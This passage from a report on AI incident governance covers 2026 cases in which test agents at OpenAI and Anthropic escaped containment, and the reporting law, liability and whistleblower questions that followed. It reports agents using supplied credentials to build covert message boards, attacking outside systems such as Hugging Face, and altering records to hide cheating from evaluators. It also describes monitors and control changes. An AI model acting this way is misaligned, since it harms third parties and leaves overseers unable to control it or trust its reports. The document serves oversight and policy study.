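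Anthropic had no comparable alert. Nobody noticed its earliest case, from April, until the July search. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

### A case between two plans

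An incident can fit neither this plan nor OpenAI's separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. For example, agents in a test might start leaving notes for each other on a shared internal service, using passwords the company gave them. Nobody authorised this, and it could make the agents much more capable. But no outsider has broken in and no data has left the company, so the security team has little reason to open a case. No customer is involved and the model may never go on sale, so the safety team may not open one either.

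Something close to this happened in May, when the agents built their first message board with credentials OpenAI had supplied, without exploiting any flaw. By July they had used what they learned to attack other systems, and the security team responded. OpenAI later conceded that such behaviour does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

OpenAI's remedy is to add a new protocol for misaligned behaviour to the AI safety plan. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause the activity, isolate systems, notify the victims and approve a restart. These are the right questions, but OpenAI has not published the answers. Its description of the protocol does not mention the Head of Preparedness.

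### Containment

Stopping a model can take days. OpenAI began shutting down the tests shortly after it investigated the alert of 19 July. By 23 July staff reported having shut down all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running. An officer therefore needs an up-to-date list of every copy of a model and who is using it, which is hard to compile during an emergency.

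Containment can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt the overloaded service in July, it wiped the agents' message board, though staff had first preserved the old storage. The EU's Code of Practice warns that information about an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of it, and requires companies to keep their incident records for at least five years.

Someone must also warn the victims, who may have to change passwords or take systems offline. Anthropic identified all three of its incidents by Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday 27 July. A weekend is a long time to leave stolen passwords in use. A written plan could require staff to call a victim as soon as they identify one, even if they can't yet explain what happened.

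### Which incidents must a company report?

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
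- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the Act's definition, a cyberattack counts as a serious incident only if it causes one of the listed harms. But the Code of Practice sets companies that signed it a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach".

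California's SB 53 calls a reportable event a critical safety incident and recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

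New York's amended RAISE Act appears to use the same definition of an incident as California's law. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, by the law firm Cooley, lists the differences between the two laws, and this definition is not among them.

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. That seems right for the first three kinds of incident in the state's definition, because nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. It is more debatable for the fourth, because OpenAI's technical report, published 16 days after the hearing, describes models that sometimes tried to erase or alter records so that an evaluator would not notice their cheating. California would still have to decide whether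 fooling a test's evaluator counts as subverting the developer's monitoring, and whether it demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk.

Few people defend the gap. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for stronger duties to share information, and OpenAI itself has asked California to toughen the law.

### Does EU law apply to a model under test?

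The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* cites a European Commission official who believes the Act can apply if the escape affects the EU market, and experts who doubt it. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office is investigating the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

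Reporting has been uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission before disclosing their incidents publicly in July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI after thousands of agents had used a German wiki as a noticeboard. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that outside researchers counted 14,666 edits. But OpenAI filed no formal report on another case, "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which also says the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

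An officer who is unsure whether to report an incident should probably report it. Under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and failing to report can lead to a fine.

### The deadlines

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
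| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
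| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The Code gives a company longer to report a death than a cyberattack. An attack may still be spreading, while it can take days to establish that a model contributed to someone's death. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has no fixed deadline, but the Act still requires it to report without undue delay.

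The Code's reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, whereas California's starts when the incident is discovered. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

Accounts differ on when New York's reporting deadline starts to run. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) says it runs from when the company determines that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says companies must report whenever they reasonably believe one has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) presents this as a deliberate contrast with California, where only a definite incident counts. Both descriptions of New York's rule predate the March 2026 amendments, so the safest course is to count from the first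 reasonable belief.

Reports go to the AI Office in the EU, to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York. California's 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, such as the police.

According to IRMI, New York requires the report to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Code also requires the chain of events, the harm and its victims, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The root cause analysis can follow.

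### A worked example

A hypothetical large developer has signed the EU Code and is subject to both state laws. On Monday 1 February 2027, an unreleased model it is testing breaks into a Belgian company's server and copies customer files. Staff discover the breach at 09:00 on Wednesday 3 February and see immediately that their model did it. Nobody is hurt, the damage is about $2 million, and the model has not deceived its developer.

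In the European Union, this is a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, so the AI company has five days from 3 February to report it. The report is due on Monday 8 February, counting 4 February as the first day. The date of the break-in doesn't affect the deadline. The AI company could argue that the exemption for testing applies, but a real company in the EU has lost real data, and the Commission official's reading suggests that the breach should be reported.

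The break-in meets neither California's nor New York's definition of a reportable incident, because it caused no death or injury, did far less than $1 billion in damage, and involved no deception. If it had qualified, the California report would have been due on Thursday 18 February and the New York report by 09:00 on Saturday 6 February.

In a variant of this case, the server belongs to a Belgian hospital and runs its medication records, and the break-in makes the system fail. As in the original case, staff learn this at 09:00 on 3 February.

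The EU deadline can drop to two days (Friday 5 February) if the disruption is serious and irreversible. A permanent loss of the records would probably qualify. If the hospital restores everything from a backup by lunchtime, the company could argue that the five-day deadline still applies. The company may not know by Friday which deadline applies, so it should work to the earlier one.

Under the American state laws, a failed hospital system is not by itself a critical safety incident, because nobody has yet been injured. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, since it covers only critical safety incidents. Read literally, these laws require an urgent warning only after the first patient has been hurt, although a warning would be most useful before then.

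Suppose staff also learn at 09:00 that a patient has received the wrong dose and been injured, and that others are in immediate danger. If the developer had lost control of the model, the incident now meets the definition. The 24-hour deadline in both states is 09:00 on Thursday 4 February.

| Rule | Break-in only | Hospital system fails, nobody hurt | Patient injured, others in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
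| EU Code | 8 February | 5 February if irreversible, otherwise 8 February | 5 February if irreversible, otherwise 8 February |
| California | No report required | No report required, read literally | Warning by 09:00 on 4 February; report by 18 February |
| New York | No report required | No report required, read literally | 24-hour deadline at 09:00 on 4 February; 72-hour deadline at 09:00 on 6 February |

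The company must also follow up its EU report. If it files on 8 February and has not resolved the incident, it must file an update by 8 March and at least every four weeks after that. If it resolves the incident on 15 March, the final report is due within 60 days, by 14 May. "Resolved" means the company has put the harm right where possible, and has assessed and reduced the risk behind it.

### Who signs the reports?

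None of these rules requires a safety officer to sign the report. OpenAI's framework makes its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU rules and its American operating company responsible for complying with California's, so each would file the report those rules require. The framework does not assign responsibility for New York. Each company would need to authorise someone to sign, and OpenAI has not disclosed whom.

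Anthropic's policy has the same gap, because the six duties it lists for its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) do not include reporting incidents to governments. It would be sensible for the safety officer to certify the facts and for the general counsel to decide which laws apply and send the reports. When a report is due within 24 hours, both need deputies who can act for them while they are asleep or on a plane.

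### Finding the cause

An officer should label the first report on an incident provisional and correct it in later reports, because first explanations often change. In its July announcement, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A month later it blamed both operations and alignment, having identified two faults in the models' behaviour: they may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic still described these findings as preliminary.

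OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident looked beyond the security hole. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents stuck on a problem that seemed impossible kept trying riskier methods instead of giving up. Patching the software alone would not have removed that cause.

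OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident, and the next break-out may look different.

### Changing the safeguards

Both companies now watch their models more closely during tests. The new monitors behind OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule read the models' written reasoning. Anthropic built a system that detects a model probing the limits of its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

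Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check that the environment is sealed before every test, and to confirm that each task has a solution. It asked them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the latter may be false, as it was in July. The new wording is still a clear instruction if somebody has left a connection open.

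New monitors help only if people act on their warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed justified warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and it is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. The safety officer is well placed to check a sample of dismissed warnings, since the people who dismiss them may be the ones whose work would stop if the warnings were upheld.

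The officer must also consider whether the incident undermines what the company has already told regulators and the public. OpenAI's framework provides for updating a model's safety report if, for example, a serious incident shows that the reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. Under the Code, a review of the whole safety framework can also be required after a serious incident or a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The agents' first connections to the internet in May would arguably have counted as near misses.

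The hardest decision may be when to restart. On 7 July, two days after it found that agents had taken over an internal service, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Anthropic was more cautious after its own incidents. It paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks and kept some on hold until staff could review them by hand. OpenAI now plans to specify who can approve a restart. That person should have to confirm in writing that the company understands both how the models got out and why they misbehaved.

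## Who holds the officer to account?

Safety officers answer mainly to their employers. California, New York and the European Union can fine an AI company for breaking their laws on frontier models, but those laws set no separate fine for the company's safety officer. Older laws do apply to individuals who lie to investigators or knowingly ignore serious warnings. The best-known cases involve security chiefs and other executives outside AI.

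### A complaint about the RSO

If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves a release before the testers have finished, a tester can report this anonymously or by name. Because the report concerns the RSO, at least one board member must receive it. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings, correct any breach it confirms and protect the tester from retaliation.

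If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the whole board promptly instead of waiting for the next quarterly update. It "may" also tell the public but does not have to, so outsiders might never learn that the officer broke the policy.

The policy does not specify who investigates the RSO. A director could pass the complaint to a company lawyer who works for the chief executive, and the chief executive may have approved the same release. In that case, the board would do better to hire its own investigator.

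Anthropic's reporting channel is also narrow, covering only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, analysed the channel's policy and noted that it is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct, including other violations of law, under policies that it had not published at the time of the analysis. An employee worried about a cyber safeguard might therefore have to work out which document covers the safeguard before knowing where to complain.

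### The yearly procedural review

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside reviewer to examine procedure, not results. The reviewer could establish, for example, that the RSO received the staff's criticism of a Risk Report before approving the report, but would not judge whether the critics were right.

Anthropic has not promised to publish these reviews, and none appears to be public. There is no mention of one in the company's log of policy updates as of July 2026. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the reviewers found, who they were, or whether a review took place every year.

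The nearest substitute is Anthropic's own review, which it summarised in October 2024. The company found a few cases in which it had not met the full letter of its policy. One set of tests was three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without these techniques, a test can make a dangerous model look harmless. In one area of risk, the tests were also not designed to show the safety margin the policy required.

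Anthropic concluded that all these lapses posed minimal risk. That may be right, and few companies publish such a list, but Anthropic was judging its own conduct. A short public summary of each outside review would let readers compare the reviewer's conclusions with the company's.

### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets employees report suspected breaches under a separate policy on raising concerns, and the company promises to investigate them. The framework does not provide for a yearly outside review of procedure or guarantee that a complaint about the Head of Preparedness will reach a director.

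An auditor of procedure could not question a safety leader about a particular decision, so the board's Safety and Security Committee has to do this instead. It can, but it has no published duty to do so on a schedule, and it publishes no regular account of what it has asked.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware watch the committee from outside. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, they obtained commitments about the committee's authority over safety, and they would have grounds to intervene if the committee became a formality.

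### Fines for the company

| Law | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | Company |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | Company |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Company |

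New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The state can also charge a developer $1,000 for each day it operates without a current disclosure statement. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act.

The limits on fines are much higher in the EU than in America. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU maximum is €600 million. A $1 million fine would be less than half an hour's revenue for a company of about that size. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for negligent as well as deliberate breaches.

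A fine on the company affects the officer only if the company penalizes the officer in turn, by cutting their bonus or dismissing them. No major AI company has published a rule for doing this. There is some justification for fining the company rather than the officer, since the officer seldom decides alone, but shareholders then pay for a decision that may have raised the value of the officer's own shares.

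### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk, its first model with that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

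The Midas Project argued that the "High" rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its users, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous, and it had tried to clarify the wording in the model's safety report.

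OpenAI also maintained that the model lacked such autonomy. The company had no definitive test for this, so it relied on indirect tests and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks without help.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding has become public. OpenAI's reading of its framework is possible, but the company published that reading only when it released the model that benefited from it. A company should settle such ambiguities before anyone knows which answer would delay a launch. The case also shows the weakness of a law that enforces whatever a company has written, because a court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised before it could decide whether the company broke that promise.

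Nor is it clear which person would have to defend the decision, because the SAG judged the model's autonomy but only advises on releases.

### California sues under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. He accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), he also accuses it of stonewalling state investigations.

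The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Using those laws spares the state from having to show that the incidents met SB 53's high threshold for a report. It can argue instead that OpenAI misled people about its controls and created a danger to the public.

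Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation and an order requiring secure test environments and monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which Bonta counts 80 known incidents. Counting each incident as one violation would make the penalty only $200,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. Still, the order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money. The company told CBS News that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

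The state is suing the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unidentified defendants. It has not named any safety officer so far, but the unidentified defendants are placeholders that would let it add individuals later. California plaintiffs routinely include such placeholders.

Florida has gone further. In a June 2026 complaint, its Attorney General seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable as OpenAI's chief executive. The suit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users and also names five OpenAI entities, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The first individual a state has pursued is therefore the person who makes OpenAI's final decisions, rather than someone who advises on them.

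### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce the Accord?

The White House Accord, in which six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, is still voluntary, though it now has deadlines. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and it has long treated broken public promises as deception. Many of its privacy cases began when a company broke its own privacy policy.

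To use this power, the FTC would have to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It would have a strong case against a company that advertised its model as "independently audited" before its auditor had started work. It would have a much weaker case against a company that only missed a deadline in the Accord, because the companies made those promises to the government, and breaking a promise does not prove that it was deceptive when made. The promise about directors would be even harder to enforce, since the companies only "aim" to hold that meeting.

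For a first offence of this kind, the FTC can usually obtain an order but not a fine. It can seek fines if the company then breaks the order. An order can also bind individuals. The FTC's 2023 order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company that exposed the data of about 2.5 million people, applied personally to its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. If Rellas runs certain other companies in future, or holds a senior security role at them, he must set up a security programme there too.

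It is unclear whether the FTC would want to act. Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump made its chairman in January 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the deadlines, according to Stan. His role there could make the agency want companies to respect the Accord, or make it reluctant to embarrass companies that had cooperated with the White House. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the administration told it to review cases that might burden AI innovation. State attorneys general can bring similar deception cases and may be more willing to do so.

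### Individuals in other industries

Security chiefs worry most about the case of Joe Sullivan, formerly of Uber. In November 2016 hackers told Sullivan that they had stolen data, which turned out to cover about 57 million users and drivers. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had testified to the agency ten days earlier. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for honest researchers. It also had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data, and nobody told the FTC about the theft.

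In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Prosecutors never charged Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, although jurors heard that Sullivan had told him about the breach.

The jury convicted Sullivan for hiding a breach from investigators, not for failing to keep hackers out. An AI safety officer would be in a comparable position if a model escaped during an official inquiry into an earlier escape and the officer hid the new one from investigators. An officer who reported the new escape promptly would not be in that position, even if bad judgement had made the escape possible.

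SolarWinds is a less clear-cut case. Russian hackers planted malicious code in the company's software and used it to enter the networks of government agencies and businesses. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. In July 2024 a judge threw out most of the claims, including those about what the company disclosed after the attack. But the judge let the SEC proceed with a claim that a security statement on the company's website was fraudulent, because the SEC alleged that Brown knew about weaknesses that contradicted it. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and cannot bring them again.

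Brown paid no penalty but spent two years as a defendant. The surviving claim matters to AI companies because they publish far longer statements about safety than SolarWinds did about passwords. An officer who approves a safety statement they know is false could face the same accusation once their company sells shares to the public.

Shareholders can also try to hold an officer to account in court. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have long held that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. In January 2023 a Delaware judge ruled, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, that officers have this duty too. The defendant, David Fairhurst, had been the company's global head of human resources. An officer's duty mostly covers the officer's own area, so Fairhurst had to watch for signs of harassment and report them upwards, but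 did not have to check the accounts.

To hold an officer liable, shareholders must show bad faith, such as consciously ignoring a warning. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the victims. The claim against Fairhurst eventually failed because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue. OpenAI's operating company is a Delaware corporation, so a safety leader there who suppressed a warning about escaping agents could face a similar claim if they were senior enough to count as an officer.

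Britain's Senior Managers Regime is the most systematic of these arrangements. It began with banks in 2016, after a financial crisis that caused large losses for which few people were held responsible. A bank must get a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior role, including chief risk officer, and must file a statement of that person's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area only if they can show the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

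Regulators do impose these fines, but rarely. In 2023 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. Abarca had not made sure that a supplier was ready before the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and the failed move locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to unmask an anonymous whistleblower. A bank may not pay such a fine on the manager's behalf.

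### Would personal liability make AI officers more careful?

A fine on the company may be smaller than the profit from launching a month early. A person who could lose their career over the same decision has a much stronger reason to read the test results properly. Personal liability can also give the officer more influence, because someone who must answer for the work can insist on enough testers and a written right to see the evidence. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulator, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the British regime had improved individual behaviour. However, the firms were answering their own supervisor, and the survey measured opinions rather than conduct.

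The main argument against liability is that it discourages people from putting their concerns in writing. Safety work depends on somebody writing "I think the filters may fail" before anyone can prove it. If that sentence could later be used as evidence against them, they may ask a lawyer first, or phone a colleague and write nothing. Since the 1970s, American aviation regulators have addressed this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days.

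Personal liability could also make safety officers harder to recruit. In a 2024 survey commissioned by BlackFog, a security company, 70% of security leaders said that stories about personal liability had worsened their opinion of the job. The survey measured attitudes rather than resignations, and BlackFog has a commercial interest in security chiefs' worries. But very few people can judge whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon, and most of them could earn as much in a job without the legal risk.

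The objection about candour is much stronger against liability for bad outcomes than against liability for concealment, which gives an officer a reason to put warnings in writing and send them on. Sullivan's conviction was for concealment. A sensible law would make the officer personally responsible for telling the board and regulators the truth and for passing on serious warnings, but would protect honest judgements that turn out to be wrong.

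Responsibility for the release itself should fall on whoever has the power to decide on it. At OpenAI that is the chief executive or a delegate, so punishing the Head of Preparedness for a bad launch would shift blame away from the person who made the decision. Anthropic's RSO shares the final decision and could fairly share the blame. The requirement for a written statement of responsibilities would be the easiest part of the British rules to copy, and would be useful even without fines.

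### Protection for staff who speak up

A board or regulator would learn about a safety officer's mistakes mostly from the officer's own staff. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting that they reasonably believe its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate.

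A large developer must also provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, give monthly updates to the person who made the disclosure, and share disclosures with its officers and directors at least quarterly. Executives accused of wrongdoing do not receive the disclosures about themselves. The quarterly requirement fills part of the gap in OpenAI's framework, because it legally entitles OpenAI's directors to regular news of such complaints regardless of what the framework says.

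An employee who sues must show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

The protection still has gaps. A product engineer who notices a danger by chance may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law might help. SB 53's list of recipients does not include journalists or outside safety organisations. A worry that models are becoming harder to understand may be too general to count as a "specific and substantial danger". New York's Act contains no whistleblower protection, as Morrison Foerster points out. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

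### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A *Wall Street Journal* report, carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account. After a news site published details of how the Astra model worked, OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

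OpenAI's research leaders say the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they add that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. It has not published its evidence, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

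All three deny having shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave for firing him, which it gave orally, was the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Korbak believes the real cause was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

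Balesni had proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says he discussed the idea with a board member and, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the *Journal* that the access itself was not the problem.

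Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a real rule about secrets and enforce it more eagerly against its critics. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but they had not seen the evidence either. An independent person who had read the messages could settle much of the dispute, and the Safety and Security Committee could appoint one. The three researchers addressed their letter about the dismissals to the committee, among others, but it has not published a response.

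Even if OpenAI was right to fire the three researchers, its process did a poor job of protecting dissent. Korbak says he received nothing in writing, and he heard the news at a meeting with the head of safety, to whom a worried safety researcher might otherwise have turned. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. Colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are obeying it, so their safest course is to say less to outsiders.

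Clearer rules would have helped. When Anthropic gave METR staff employee-like access in October, it told its employees to share information with METR's staff except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. Employees can follow a rule like that, and a company can enforce it without seeming to punish criticism.

It is also uncertain whether SB 53 would protect the three. The law probably covers employees who do their kind of work, and it protects warnings they gave to their superiors, but its list of protected disclosures does not include conversations with METR or Greenblatt. If they sued, the outcome could depend on whether OpenAI can prove that it would have dismissed equally careless employees who had never complained.

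Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but so far it has not. In November the company gave METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to its internal systems under a pilot programme, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

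Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives took up the case in a letter of 29 October, which asks Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). It also cites a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November, and no reply has become public.
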